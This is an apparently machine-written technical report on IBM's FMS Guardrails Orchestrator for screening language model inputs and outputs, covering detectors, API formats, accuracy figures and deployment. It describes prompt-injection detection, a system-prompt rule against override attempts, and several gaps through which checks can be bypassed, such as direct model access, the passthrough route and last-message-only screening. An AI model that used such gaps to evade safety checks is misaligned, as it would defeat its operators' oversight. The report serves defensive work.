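# IBM's FMS Guardrails Orchestrator for screening the inputs and outputs of language models

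## What the orchestrator does and how a request passes through it

The FMS Guardrails Orchestrator is an open-source server that screens the inputs and outputs of a large language model. IBM leads its development, and Red Hat ships it in OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI models, under the name TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator. It suits organizations that run a language model themselves and want to check its inputs and outputs without changing the model. Separate services do the checking. The server sends them the text, collects their findings and returns those findings to the application that made the request. Red Hat labels the orchestrator legacy in *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* and directs users to a different tool, NeMo Guardrails.

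Misiura, Xu and Dahlem (2025), in *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator*, describe a typical customer as a business that has fine-tuned a model on its own data and wants to reject off-topic questions and flag toxic answers before they damage its brand. Its developers cannot guarantee that the model will work as intended, because the same prompt can produce different answers, some of them false, and because users can add instructions that override the developers' own (prompt injection). The developers can still restrict the model's inputs and catch some of its unwanted outputs.

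Red Hat (2026) shows where such checks sit, using a demonstration voice agent that takes orders for an imaginary pizza shop. The developers first told the agent in its system prompt to ignore attempts to override its instructions, which made it much harder to talk the agent into changing a price. They then added one check on the customer's words before the model receives them and another on the reply before it is converted to speech. These checks still run when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

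A guardrail is a check on a model's input or output that runs outside the model while the model is in use. A detector is a service that receives text and reports whether it contains a given kind of content, such as an email address or hate speech. It usually attaches a score to each finding, which counts as a detection if the score is at or above a threshold. Many detectors also report a span, the start and end character positions of the detected passage, so that an application can, for example, mask a credit card number and keep the rest of the message. A chunker splits text into pieces, such as sentences, before detectors receive it. The generation server runs the language model being guarded.

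### Where the project came from

The idea of small, separate detectors is older than the product. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM Research's work on a library of them. For each kind of harm, the researchers gathered or generated labeled examples and used them to fine-tune a compact classifier, a model that assigns labels to text. These classifiers have around 30 million parameters, compared with several billion for a typical language model. An automated search for an efficient design found one that kept 95% of the accuracy of a standard small classifier and ran seven times faster on an ordinary processor.

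They argued against building all the safety into the language model partly for practical reasons. Training is expensive, suitable data may not exist, and a company that reaches a model only through an API cannot retrain it. They also cited evidence that fine-tuning a model weakens its safety training. A company that adapts a model to its own data may therefore undo the original developer's protections, but fine-tuning does not change an external detector.

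IBM used the detector for explicit hate, abuse and profanity (HAP) to filter training data for its Granite language models. It also ran that detector and two others as guardrails in an internal prompting laboratory with more than 25,000 users, who found that the detector for implicit hate often flagged harmless text. In a separate evaluation, the researchers asked several language models provocative questions and compared the detectors' labels for the answers with those of human or AI judges. The detectors had trouble with long answers because most of their training examples were short. The orchestrator cannot correct such errors because it only passes text to the detectors and reports their scores.

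The orchestrator's code is in the foundation-model-stack organization on GitHub, hence the letters FMS in its name. IBM Research's *Foundation Model Stack* page describes the organization as hosting open-source work on developing, training, tuning and running foundation models. IBM created the repository around spring 2024, judging by its age in Ecosyste.ms' *fms-guardrails-orchestrator* entry. The code is licensed under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification.

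Red Hat is connected to the orchestrator through TrustyAI, an open-source community that builds tools for explaining, monitoring and safely serving AI models. TrustyAI has been independent of its parent project, Kogito, since 2021, and Red Hat describes itself as a major contributor. Evaline Ju (evaline-ju on GitHub), a senior engineer on IBM's watsonx platform, proposed the integration in an undated GitHub discussion, *TrustyAI integration with Guardrails*. Under the proposal, TrustyAI's users would get real-time detections in their applications and could bring their own detectors. Building and maintaining official orchestrator images was left to a separate discussion, so TrustyAI's developers could take part without knowing Rust, the language the orchestrator is written in.

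### The parts and what each one does

Applications send their requests to the orchestrator. It reads each request, identifies the requested detectors, sends them the text, calls the language model if the request requires it, and assembles the reply. Its developers wrote it in Rust using Tokio, a library that lets one program keep many network calls open at once, which suits a server that spends most of its time waiting for other servers. A configuration file holds the addresses of the generation server and every detector, along with a default threshold for each detector. Red Hat suggests 0.5 as a safe starting point for the threshold.

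Detector servers evaluate the text, and they vary widely in size. The simplest match fixed patterns, such as the format of a US social security number. Others run a classifier like those from IBM Research. Ju (2025) notes that some newer guardrail models, including IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, are generative language models that can recognize several risks.

The chunker is optional. It splits text because a model-based detector can accept only a limited amount at a time, and because a finding about one sentence is more useful than one about ten pages. In OpenShift AI, though, Red Hat supports only the `whole_doc_chunker` setting, which keeps the document in one piece. An installer there should test detectors on texts as long as the real ones, because IBM's researchers had trouble with long answers.

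The generation server, usually the open-source program vLLM, runs the guarded model. In the proposal to TrustyAI, evaline-ju treated it as separate from the guardrails components, deployed and maintained on its own. A company can therefore put the orchestrator in front of a model that is already running. But applications can still bypass every check by calling the model at its old address, unless whoever runs the network blocks that access.

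### Why the detectors are separate services

*ADR 003*, one of the project's architecture decision records (ADRs), explains that different uses call for different detectors, and that the orchestrator should work with many of them without much change to its own code. The developers therefore defined a common interface, the detector API, which any detector can implement. The API groups detectors by what they need to read: a single text, a prompt together with the model's answer, a whole chat history, or a text together with reference documents. For example, a detector for email addresses needs only the text, while one that judges whether an answer fits the question needs both the question and the answer.

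This arrangement lets detector developers choose their own tools. The orchestrator is written in Rust, while TrustyAI writes its collection of detectors entirely in Python, the language of most machine-learning libraries. Operators can also give each service the hardware it needs. Achintalwar and colleagues report that many of their detectors run without a graphics processor, so a company can add copies of a busy detector on cheap machines and keep its graphics processors for the language model.

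A detector that runs as its own service can also be reused to check text that has not passed through a language model. *ADR 004* adds orchestrator endpoints that run detectors without calling the model. A company could, for example, use its chatbot's detector to check stored documents.

This design requires a longer chain of network calls and more services to keep running. The orchestrator avoids some of the delay by calling detectors in parallel, according to *ADR 005*, so five detectors take about as long as the slowest one. The input and output checks still happen at separate stages, so for a reply that arrives in one piece, the total wait is roughly the time taken by the slowest input detector, plus the model, plus the slowest output detector. A large generative detector at both stages could add a noticeable delay, while a pattern matcher would add almost none.

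For the endpoints in *ADR 004*, the developers decided that the whole request fails if any detector fails. This prevents an application from mistaking unchecked text for clean text, but each extra detector makes a request more likely to fail. If five detectors each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, about one request in 200 will fail because of a detector. Each service also needs its own network address and, on a secured network, its own certificates and access token.

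NeMo Guardrails, by contrast, lets users write a check as a Python function that runs inside the NeMo server, as well as connect external detectors, according to Red Hat. A small team with one or two simple checks therefore has fewer components to run. The orchestrator's design is more useful when several teams share detectors or when the detectors are models that need their own hardware.

### One chat request from start to end

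Misiura and colleagues illustrate the flow with a language model named `llm` and a HAP detector named `hap`. A user writes, "You dotard, I really hate this stuff." The application sends this message to the orchestrator's `/api/v2/chat/completions-detection` endpoint, not to the model.

The request body follows OpenAI's chat format, with the model's name and a list of messages. It has one addition to that format, a `detectors` block with separate entries for input and output. In this example the application lists `hap` under both, but an application can list different detectors for each, such as one for prompt injection on the input and one for personal data on the output. Under the design in *ADR 005*, the orchestrator rejects the request with an error if it lists no detectors.

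The orchestrator looks up `hap` in its configuration, finds the detector's address and picks out the text to check. *Document detector rules* (Ju and gkumbhat, 2024) specifies that a detector that reads plain text receives only the last message of the input, because rechecking a growing chat history at every turn would waste work. This request has only one message, so nothing is missed. In a longer chat, such a detector would miss an insult or an attack that a user had spread over several messages, each harmless alone. Detectors that read the full history are meant to catch such cases. The rules also exclude messages containing results from software tools, because they may contain code.

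The detector scores the message and returns its findings, or an empty list if it has none. Misiura and colleagues write that if the detector reports HAP content, the orchestrator warns the user and does not send the message to the model. However, *ADR 011*, a proposal, describes a server that only presents the findings and lets the application decide what to do.

If the user writes something polite instead, the orchestrator forwards the message to the generation server. It also forwards any extra settings in the request, such as those specific to vLLM, and leaves the server to validate them. The model's answer goes back to the orchestrator before the user receives any of it.

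The output check repeats the procedure on the model's text. If an application asks a chat model for several alternative answers at once, the orchestrator runs the output detectors on each one separately. The user receives the answer if `hap` finds nothing. Misiura and colleagues write that otherwise the user gets a warning and no text from the model.

The reply also keeps OpenAI's format, but adds a `detections` block and a `warnings` block. The `detections` block lists each finding with the name of the detector that produced it and the number of the message or answer where it was found. The `warnings` block reports problems that did not stop the request. Detectors run in parallel and finish in no fixed order, so the orchestrator sorts findings that have a span by where they start in the text. The developers only added to the format so that software written for it would need little rework.

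Many chat applications show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but a detector that checks whole sentences cannot start until a sentence is complete. The design in *ADR 005* therefore has the orchestrator collect the model's words into chunks and release each chunk only after all the detectors have processed it. The user sees the answer arrive in larger pieces and slightly later.

### Kubernetes terms used in the rest of the report

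OpenShift AI runs on Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs) across a group of machines called a cluster. To install the orchestrator, an administrator writes a ConfigMap and a custom resource. The ConfigMap stores settings as pairs of names and values, including the addresses of the model and the detectors. The custom resource, of the type `GuardrailsOrchestrator`, describes the orchestrator to be run, in a format that an extension adds to Kubernetes. The TrustyAI operator, a program that reads such descriptions and creates what they call for, then starts a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts, which consists of one or more containers that share a network address. The operator also gives the pod an address that applications outside the cluster can reach. Red Hat can add its pattern-matching detectors to the pod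 as a sidecar, a helper container that runs alongside the main program.

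## Choosing detectors and connecting them through the detector API

The detector API specifies only the format of requests and responses, so a detector can run anything from a short pattern search to a language model with eight billion parameters.

### Endpoints for four kinds of input

*ADR 003* defines a separate endpoint for each kind of input that a detector may need.

| Kind of analysis | What the detector receives | Example of a check | Endpoint in *ADR 003* |
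|---|---|---|---|
| Text | One or more separate texts, from the user or the model | Does the text contain an email address? | `/api/v1/text/contents` |
| Generation | A prompt and the model's answer to it | Does the answer address the question? | `/api/v1/text/generation` |
| Chat | The messages of a conversation | Has the user spread an attack over several messages? | `/api/v1/text/context/chat` |
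| Context | A text with documents or web addresses | Do the documents support the answer? | `/api/v1/text/context/doc` |

The chat path has changed since the developers wrote this record. The open-source *vllm-detector-adapter*, which adds detector endpoints to a vLLM server, uses `/api/v1/text/chat`. The path for single texts is unchanged in Red Hat's current documentation. Detector developers should take the paths from the API specification for their orchestrator version, because the design records can be out of date.

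The API also allows more than Red Hat supports. According to the documentation for OpenShift AI 3.5, Red Hat supports only detectors of the type `text_contents`, which use the first endpoint in the table, and only the `whole_doc_chunker`. Supported detectors therefore cannot compare an answer with its question, check it against documents or read a whole conversation. A company that needs such checks has to run them outside the supported configuration or use another tool.

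### A request and its response

This request checks two invented texts for credit card numbers and email addresses, using the format that Red Hat documents for its built-in detector:

```json
{
  "contents": [
    "Write to ana@example.com",
    "Thank you"
  ],
  "detector_params": {
    "regex": ["credit-card", "email"]
  }
}
```

A `detector-id` header identifies the detector, and `detector_params` holds any settings specific to it. The response could look like this:

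```json
[
  [
    {
      "start": 9,
      "end": 24,
      "text": "ana@example.com",
      "detection": "EmailAddress",
      "detection_type": "PII",
      "score": 1.0,
      "evidence": []
    }
  ],
  []
]
```

The `contents` field takes a list because many detectors process a batch of texts more efficiently than one text at a time. The response must contain one list of findings per text, in the same order, with an empty list for a text that has none. If a detector left out the empty lists, the orchestrator could attach a finding to the wrong text.

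The `start` and `end` fields give the span. According to *ADR 011*, only the contents endpoint returns spans. Detectors on the other endpoints return a single list of findings about the input as a whole, so an application can block or flag the text but cannot use the findings to mask specific words.

The `detection` field names the finding, and `detection_type` gives its broader category, such as PII or HAP. The `score` can be a probability, a confidence value or some other number the detector's developer chose, so 0.8 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. The `evidence` field is for the reasons behind a decision. Each item has a name and can have a text value and a score.

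Newer detection models produce information that does not fit these fields. Llama Guard can add a category code to its "unsafe" verdict, and Granite Guardian began reporting high or low confidence in version 3.2. *ADR 011* proposes a `metadata` field for this extra information, which can contain entries with any name and any type of value. The developers considered putting the information under `evidence`, but values there must be text, and a confidence label does not explain a decision. They also considered adding each item as a top-level field, but this would have made the API harder to document because every detector could return different fields.

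*ADR 011* was still "Proposed" in April 2026, whereas *ADR 003* is "Accepted". Before building an application that depends on `metadata`, a developer should check that the installed orchestrator passes it on.

The detector API is also useful without the orchestrator. LiteLLM's *IBM Guardrails* describes how LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to language models, can call a detector's contents endpoint directly. A company that builds a `text_contents` detector can therefore keep using it if it later replaces the orchestrator.

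### Pattern and file-type checks

Red Hat's built-in detector, which needs no graphics processor, is the cheapest one to start with. It uses regular expressions, which describe text patterns, to find US social security numbers, credit card numbers, email addresses, IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, US phone numbers and UK postcodes. Operators can add their own expressions, for example to match the format of a company's customer numbers.

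Patterns work well when the unwanted content has a fixed form. They miss a phone number written out in words, and none of the supplied patterns covers people's names or street addresses. They can also flag a harmless number that has the right format.

The same detector can check whether a text is valid JSON, XML or YAML and whether it follows a given schema. This is useful when another program has to read the model's answer. Red Hat describes the check as detecting valid JSON, but an application usually needs a warning when the JSON is broken. Developers should send one valid and one broken sample to see which produces a finding.

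TrustyAI's *Detector Algorithms for the FMS Guardrails Orchestrator* offers custom checks, written as Python functions, for logic that a pattern cannot express. Red Hat labels this feature a developer preview.

### Classifiers from Hugging Face

A classifier can recognize an insult or an attack that has no fixed wording. TrustyAI provides a server that loads text classifiers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and serves them at the contents endpoint. The operator must supply a model and specify which of its classes are harmless, but does not have to write any detector code.

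The `SAFE_LABELS` setting lists the numbers of the classes treated as safe. Red Hat's example is a model with four classes and the setting `[0, 1]`. Texts that the model assigns to class 0 or 1 pass, while those in class 2 or 3 trigger the guardrail. The default is `[0]`, which in this example would also flag every text in class 1. If a model has two classes and the harmless one is number 1, the default would flag the harmless texts and pass the harmful ones. Sending the detector one known text from each class quickly reveals such a mistake.

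Red Hat's standard example of a classifier is `granite-guardian-hap-38m`, which detects hate, abuse and profanity in English. IBM (2024) made it by reducing RoBERTa, a language model for classifying text, from 12 layers to 4. The smaller model has 38 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor. IBM also offers a 12-layer version that is more accurate but slower.

This classifier does not detect prompt injection, personal data or false statements. IBM warns that it may miss nuanced meanings and make mistakes on text unlike its training data, and that earlier research has found biases in hate speech detection in general. IBM's recipe for checking documents passes them to the model sentence by sentence, but OpenShift AI's `whole_doc_chunker` sends the whole text at once. IBM's sample code cuts off anything beyond the model's length limit. If a detector server does the same, it will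 miss an insult at the end of a long answer.

Red Hat Developer's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) compares two ways of detecting prompt injection, regular expressions and a classifier based on DeBERTa, a compact language model. The test ran on a laptop and used public datasets with roughly equal numbers of safe and risky prompts.

| Result | Regular expressions | DeBERTa classifier |
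|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Safe prompts allowed | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Median time per decision | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |
| Time within which 95% of decisions finished | 20.7 ms | 294 ms |

The expressions did little better than chance because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many different ways. The classifier caught five times as many attacks and raised slightly fewer false alarms, but it still missed more than one attack in six. Its median delay of 45 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable in a chat, though some prompts took much longer.

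Red Hat ran this test through NeMo Guardrails. The same classifier with the same settings should make similar decisions behind the orchestrator, but the delay would differ because the orchestrator calls its detectors over a network.

### Granite Guardian and other generative judges

IBM's large Granite Guardian models have almost the same name as the small HAP classifier but work differently. Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, released in April 2026, is a generative language model with about 200 times as many parameters as the classifier. It takes a conversation followed by a written criterion and outputs yes or no. IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* lists ready-made criteria for harm, social bias, jailbreaking, violence, profanity and unethical behavior. Others cover answers that do not address the question, claims that the supplied documents do not support, and faulty calls to software tools. Users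 can also write their own criteria, such as a limit of three sentences per answer.

In one of IBM's examples, a document gives Jonas Mekas's birth date as December 24, 1922, and the date he first showed a film as July 16, 1964. An answer then states that he first showed the film on December 24, 1922. Neither a pattern matcher nor a HAP classifier would flag this answer, because every name and date in it appears in the document and nothing in it is offensive. Granite Guardian flags the claim because it can compare the answer with the document.

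Operators can connect such models to the orchestrator by serving them through *vllm-detector-adapter*, which Ju presented at a conference in June 2025. The adapter supports Granite Guardian (the default) and Meta's Llama Guard. Requests to its chat endpoint contain a list of messages and, in `detector_params`, any settings for the model. For example, setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation in the model's verdicts.

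Red Hat does not support this chat endpoint in OpenShift AI. TrustyAI's Hugging Face server can instead load some generative Granite models and serve them at the contents endpoint. A model used this way receives each text on its own, so it could judge whether a message is harmful but could not check an answer against a document, as in the film example. TrustyAI also provides `llm_judge`, a detector that can use a general-purpose language model to judge text by criteria written in plain language.

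Generative judges need much more hardware. Traefik, which sells gateway software, estimates that an 8B Granite Guardian model takes about 16 GB of graphics memory at 16-bit precision, or 8 GB at 8-bit. IBM recommends the large models for monitoring, risk assessment and spot checks, where moderate cost and delay are acceptable, and the small HAP classifier where cost and delay must be lower. A busy chatbot could therefore run the small classifier on every message and the large model on a sample.

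IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English. The company warns that attackers may be able to manipulate the model and that users need to test their own criteria. The model can write out its reasoning before the verdict, but IBM cautions that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### How accurate Granite Guardian is

IBM reports two measures, F1 and balanced accuracy. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that the model flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. Balanced accuracy averages the model's success rates on cases that meet the criterion and cases that do not, so guessing scores about 0.5. The table compares version 4.1 with the version it replaces, 3.3. Both models gave verdicts without written reasoning.

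| What the model had to detect | Test | Measure | Version 3.3 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Ten safety tests | F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Claims the documents do not support | LM-AggreFact | Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| Faulty calls to software tools | FC Reward Bench | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whether an answer meets several set constraints | IFEval Multi-Constraint | Balanced accuracy | 0.458 | 0.844 |
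| Whether an answer meets detailed requirements | InfoBench, labeled by people | Balanced accuracy | 0.535 | 0.706 |

Version 4.1 is much better than version 3.3 at applying criteria that users write themselves, a task on which 3.3 was close to guessing, but it is no better at detecting harm. Based on these figures, a company that uses 3.3 only to screen for harmful content has little reason to upgrade. On harm detection, version 4.1 scored 0.78 with written reasoning and 0.79 without it, so an operator screening for harm can turn reasoning off to get faster verdicts.

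The scores behind these averages vary widely. Version 4.1 scored between 0.44 and 1.00 on the individual safety tests. It scored 0.78 on ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts to a public chatbot. Its balanced accuracy on LM-AggreFact's 11 datasets ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The lowest scores were on a set of news summaries and a set of expert questions, so a company with similar material should not rely on the average.

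Some of the errors may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that three people labeled each training example for the first version, and that they agreed less often about jailbreaking than about violence or profanity. That version achieved an AUC of 0.871 on harmful content. AUC measures performance across all possible thresholds, so it is not comparable with the F1 scores above.

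IBM itself produced the figures in the table. For outside evidence on earlier versions, IBM points to GuardBench, a 40-dataset benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, on which Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes version 4.1 and two versions of Llama Guard in a comparison on 7,232 prompts. The comparison was made in partnership with Nvidia, whose own guardrail models were among those tested. No single model was best, as some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. The comparison covered users' prompts but not models' answers.

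All these tests measure detectors in isolation. No published evaluation appears to cover the orchestrator together with a set of detectors, so an operator has to measure the combined error rate and delay on their own installation.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Red Hat's suggested threshold of 0.5 is only a starting point, and the company notes that suitable values vary by detector. Padhi and colleagues derive Granite Guardian's confidence score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a score of 0.5 means the two answers are equally likely. It may not mean that for a detector with another kind of score. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through. It has little effect on a pattern matcher, which either finds a match or does not.

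False alarms become more common as an operator adds detectors. If four detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent, all four pass a harmless text about 96.1% of the time (0.99⁴), so together they flag about 3.9% of harmless texts. If the same four also check the model's answers, about 7.7% of harmless exchanges trigger at least one alarm. Real detectors often react to the same words, which lowers the total, but it can't fall below the rate of the detector with the most false alarms.

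The rarity of attacks matters even more, because a detector that looks accurate in a balanced test can still annoy many customers with false alarms in real use. In Red Hat's test, half the prompts were attacks, and the DeBERTa classifier wrongly blocked about 2.3% of the safe ones. If a company's chatbot received 100,000 prompts and only 100 were attacks, the classifier would, at the same error rates, catch 82 attacks and block about 2,280 harmless prompts, or roughly 28 false alarms for every attack caught.

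Operators should set thresholds using texts from their own application, including many harmless ones. Red Hat Developer points out that a guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a test containing only risky prompts. The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Artificial Analysis suggests accepting more false alarms in medical tools and child safety, where a single miss may be unacceptable, and fewer in consumer chat and creative tools, where needless blocking frustrates legitimate users.

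## Sending requests and acting on what the detectors find

An application can ask the orchestrator to check a standalone text, or to check a chat message, call the language model and check the answer. The orchestrator withholds text only when a detector flags the input to the model. The application has to handle flagged answers itself unless it uses the Guardrails Gateway, an optional service that can replace them.

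### Checking text on its own

*ADR 004* defines three endpoints that only run detectors and a fourth that also calls the model.

| Endpoint | What the application sends | What the detectors check |
|---|---|---|
| `/api/v2/text/detection/content` | One text | The text |
| `/api/v2/text/detection/chat` | The messages of a conversation | The conversation |
| `/api/v2/text/detection/context` | A text with documents | The text in light of the documents |
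| `/api/v2/text/generation-detection` | A prompt for the model | The prompt and the model's answer together |

Only `/api/v2/text/detection/content` works with `text_contents` detectors, the one type that Red Hat supports. An example in Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety* uses it to look for email addresses:

```json
{
  "content": "my email is test@domain.com",
  "detectors": {
    "built-in-detector": {"regex": ["email"]}
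  }
}
```

The response contains one finding:

```json
{
  "detections": [
    {
      "detector_id": "regex",
      "detection_type": "pii",
      "detection": "EmailAddress",
      "text": "test@domain.com",
      "start": 12,
      "end": 27,
      "score": 1.0
    }
  ]
}
```

Positions start at 0, and `end` is the position just after the last character. The address has 15 characters, so its span runs from 12 to 27. To mask it, an application keeps everything before position 12, inserts a placeholder and continues from position 27, which gives "my email is [email]".

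The application must apply the span to exactly the text it sent. In a log from Red Hat's voice agent, the span for "You are a stupid robot." runs from 1 to 24, although the sentence has only 23 characters. The transcribed speech may have started with a space. If so, masking a trimmed copy would leave the first letter visible.

The orchestrator puts the findings of all detectors into one list, and the `detector_id` field identifies the detector that produced each finding. In this example the detector is named `built-in-detector` in the request and `regex` in the response. This is probably an editing error, because the same example in Red Hat's older guide, *Configuring the Guardrails Orchestrator service*, has `regex` in both places. The name in a request has to match the one in the orchestrator's configuration.

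According to LiteLLM, this endpoint can run several detectors but accepts only one text per request, while a detector's own endpoint accepts several texts. A company running one detector on thousands of stored documents can therefore send fewer requests by calling the detector directly. It also needs to check the scores and not just count the findings, because a detector can return a finding for harmless text. When Red Hat sent a question about making espresso directly to a prompt-injection detector, the response contained a finding labeled "SAFE" with a score of about 0.000001.

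Applications can also reach the orchestrator through OGX, a server in OpenShift AI that lets them register a set of detectors as a "shield". In Red Hat's examples, the shield returns a status and a score for each message but not the position of the flagged text, so an application can use the result to block a message but not to mask part of it.

### Checking a chat message and the answer

The `/api/v2/chat/completions-detection` endpoint, which *ADR 005* describes, takes an ordinary OpenAI-style chat request with a `detectors` block. This invented request checks the user's message for email addresses and hateful language, and the answer for hateful language only:

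```json
{
  "model": "llm",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Write to me at test@example.com"}
  ],
  "detectors": {
    "input": {
      "built-in-detector": {"regex": ["email"]},
      "hap": {}
    },
    "output": {
      "hap": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The braces after each detector's name hold its settings, which can include a threshold for this request. Empty braces keep the defaults. The response below follows the format in *AI Guardrails for LLM safety*, a guide from Alauda, another software company that packages the orchestrator. The example omits a few routine fields and shortens the warning.

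```json
{
  "choices": [],
  "usage": {"prompt_tokens": 0, "completion_tokens": 0, "total_tokens": 0},
  "detections": {
    "input": [
      {
        "message_index": 0,
        "results": [
          {
            "detector_id": "built-in-detector",
            "detection_type": "pii",
            "detection": "EmailAddress",
            "text": "test@example.com",
            "start": 15,
            "end": 31,
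            "score": 1.0
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  },
  "warnings": [
    {"type": "UNSUITABLE_INPUT", "message": "Unsuitable input detected."}
  ]
}
```

The `choices` list normally contains the model's answers. `message_index` gives the position of the flagged message in the request, counting from 0. Findings about answers appear under `output` and have a `choice_index` instead.

Developers should include a `detectors` block in every request. *ADR 005* calls for an error if the block is missing, but Red Hat's documentation shows a request without it getting a normal answer from the model, and Alauda's presents this as a way to make a plain chat request. An application that omits the block by mistake will therefore receive unchecked answers and no error message.

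### Who blocks flagged text

Misiura and colleagues describe an orchestrator that blocks flagged inputs and answers, whereas *ADR 011* leaves the application to mask the text, call the model again or show the findings to its users.

Misiura and colleagues are right about inputs. Sample responses to flagged messages from both Red Hat and Alauda have an empty `choices` list and a count of zero prompt tokens, so the model never processed the messages. To mask an email address and carry on, an application has to edit the message itself and send it again.

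For outputs, the design supports *ADR 011*. *ADR 005* commits to adding information to the reply without modifying `choices`, and `choice_index` identifies which answer each finding belongs to. The application therefore receives the flagged answer along with the finding and is responsible for withholding that answer. A developer can confirm this on an installed version by running an email detector on the output only, asking the model to invent an email address and checking whether the address still appears in `choices`.

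| What happened | Does the model receive the message? | What `choices` contains |
|---|---|---|
| Input flagged, direct call to the orchestrator | No | Nothing |
| Output flagged, direct call to the orchestrator | Yes | The flagged answer |
| Input flagged, gateway with a fallback message | No | The fallback message |
| Input flagged, gateway without a fallback message | No | Nothing |
| Output flagged, gateway with a fallback message | Yes | The fallback message |
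| Output flagged, gateway without a fallback message | Yes | Probably the flagged answer |

When developers connect an existing chat application to the orchestrator, the application may crash if a detector flags the input, because it expects at least one answer and receives none. In Red Hat's voice agent, LangChain, the library used to call the model, raised an error when `choices` was empty. The agent's developer used that error as the signal to play a spoken refusal.

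Software written for OpenAI's format may ignore the `detections` and `warnings` fields and display a flagged answer as if it were clean. In the voice agent, the OpenAI client library removed both fields before the application could log them, so the developer had to add code that read the raw response first. Applications should check both fields before they show any text.

The findings also include the text that triggered them. If an application logs every finding from a PII detector, its logs will contain the email addresses and card numbers that the detector was meant to protect.

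### The Guardrails Gateway

With the gateway, the operator chooses the detectors instead of the application. The operator defines routes, each with a fixed set of detectors and its own chat endpoint. A route named `pii`, for example, is available at `/pii/v1/chat/completions`. An application can use this route by changing the address it calls, without a `detectors` block in its requests. The gateway supports only chat requests, not OpenAI's older `/v1/completions` format.

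The example in TrustyAI's *vllm-orchestrator-gateway* has a route that checks answers for personal data. Its main settings are:

```yaml
routes:
  - name: pii
    fallback_message: "I'm sorry, I'm afraid I can't do that."
    detectors: [regex-language]
detectors:
  - name: regex-language
    detector_params:
      regex: [email, ssn]
    output: true
    input: false
```

A user sends two messages through this route. In the first, the user asks the model to say hello at an email address, and in the second, the user gives a nine-digit number as their social security number. Because `input` is `false`, no detector checks these messages, and both the address and the number reach the model.

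TrustyAI shows two possible results. In one, the model comments on the personal data without repeating it, and the user receives the answer unchanged. In the other, the answer includes the email address, so the detector flags it and the gateway replaces the whole answer with the fallback message. The reply still lists 83 completion tokens, so the model wrote a full answer before the gateway discarded it.

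The finding gives the address's span as 152 to 176. Those positions refer to the discarded answer, since the fallback message is only 38 characters long. The finding also contains the address itself, so replacing the answer does not remove the address from the response.

This route keeps the model from repeating an email address to the user, but it does not keep personal data from reaching the model. Setting `input` to `true` would only partly fix that, because a plain-text detector reads only the last message of the input, which here contains the number. The detector would not check the email address in the earlier message, and if it did not flag the number, both would reach the model.

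The example may well miss the social security number, because Red Hat lists the pattern as `us-social-security-number`, not `ssn`. The built-in detector also accepts custom expressions, so it might just search for the letters `ssn`. Anyone who copies the example should use the current name and test it with numbers written with and without hyphens.

Checking only the output makes sense when the question is harmless but the answer may not be. In TrustyAI's demonstration of a lemonade stand chatbot, a detector uses a pattern to match the names of rival fruits. The question "Can you list some healthy fruit juices?" contains none of them and passes the input check. The model recommends apple, orange, pineapple, grape and cranberry juice, and the detector flags all five.

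Two input detectors on the same route cannot share a server, and neither can two output detectors, but an input detector and an output detector can. For example, an operator cannot put one input detector for email addresses and another for credit cards on a route if both run on the built-in detector's server. This is probably because the orchestrator's request format identifies each detector by its server's name, which can appear only once under `input` and once under `output`. The operator can instead list both patterns under one detector, as in the example above, or create two routes.

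When the TrustyAI operator generates the gateway's configuration, it also creates a `passthrough` route without any detectors, according to Red Hat. Anyone who can reach the gateway can use that route to bypass the detectors, so administrators should remove it if all traffic needs checks.

The generated `all` route may not check much either. Alauda notes that its built-in detector starts with a placeholder expression, which the operator has to replace with a real pattern such as `email`. The developer of Red Hat's voice agent found that the automatically configured gateway sent empty sets of detectors, and had to write the configuration by hand. After any change, an operator should test each route with a text that ought to trigger a detector.

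### Streaming

Under the design in *ADR 005*, when an application streams an answer in checked chunks, each chunk's text and findings arrive in the same event. If the third sentence of an answer contains an insult, the application can drop that sentence before the user sees it, though the user will already have read the first two.

Some detectors need the whole answer, so the orchestrator sends their findings in the last event before the marker that closes the stream. By then the application has received all the text and has probably displayed it. It can delete the answer from the screen or add a warning, but the user may already have read it. The developers considered holding back all the text until these detectors had finished, but decided against it because the answer would no longer really be streamed.

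This affects every output detector in a supported OpenShift AI installation, because `whole_doc_chunker` passes the answer to the detectors all at once. Under *ADR 005*, all their findings would arrive at the end of the stream, after the text. Streaming may not work in these installations at all. In June 2026, the developer of Red Hat's voice agent reported that the orchestrator had no streaming support, because the detectors need the complete text.

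An application that must keep flagged answers from its users should therefore turn streaming off, wait for the complete response and check the detectors' findings before showing anything. Users then wait longer for the first words. The added delay may be small for a short answer, but a long one can take many seconds to generate.

### Failed detectors and unchecked content

If one detector fails, the whole request to an *ADR 004* endpoint fails, and the application has to decide whether to try again, refuse the text or use it unchecked. A bank's chatbot should probably refuse the text, while an internal tool for summarizing public documents might use it unchecked. A request also fails if it combines detectors of different types, such as one for single texts and one for whole conversations.

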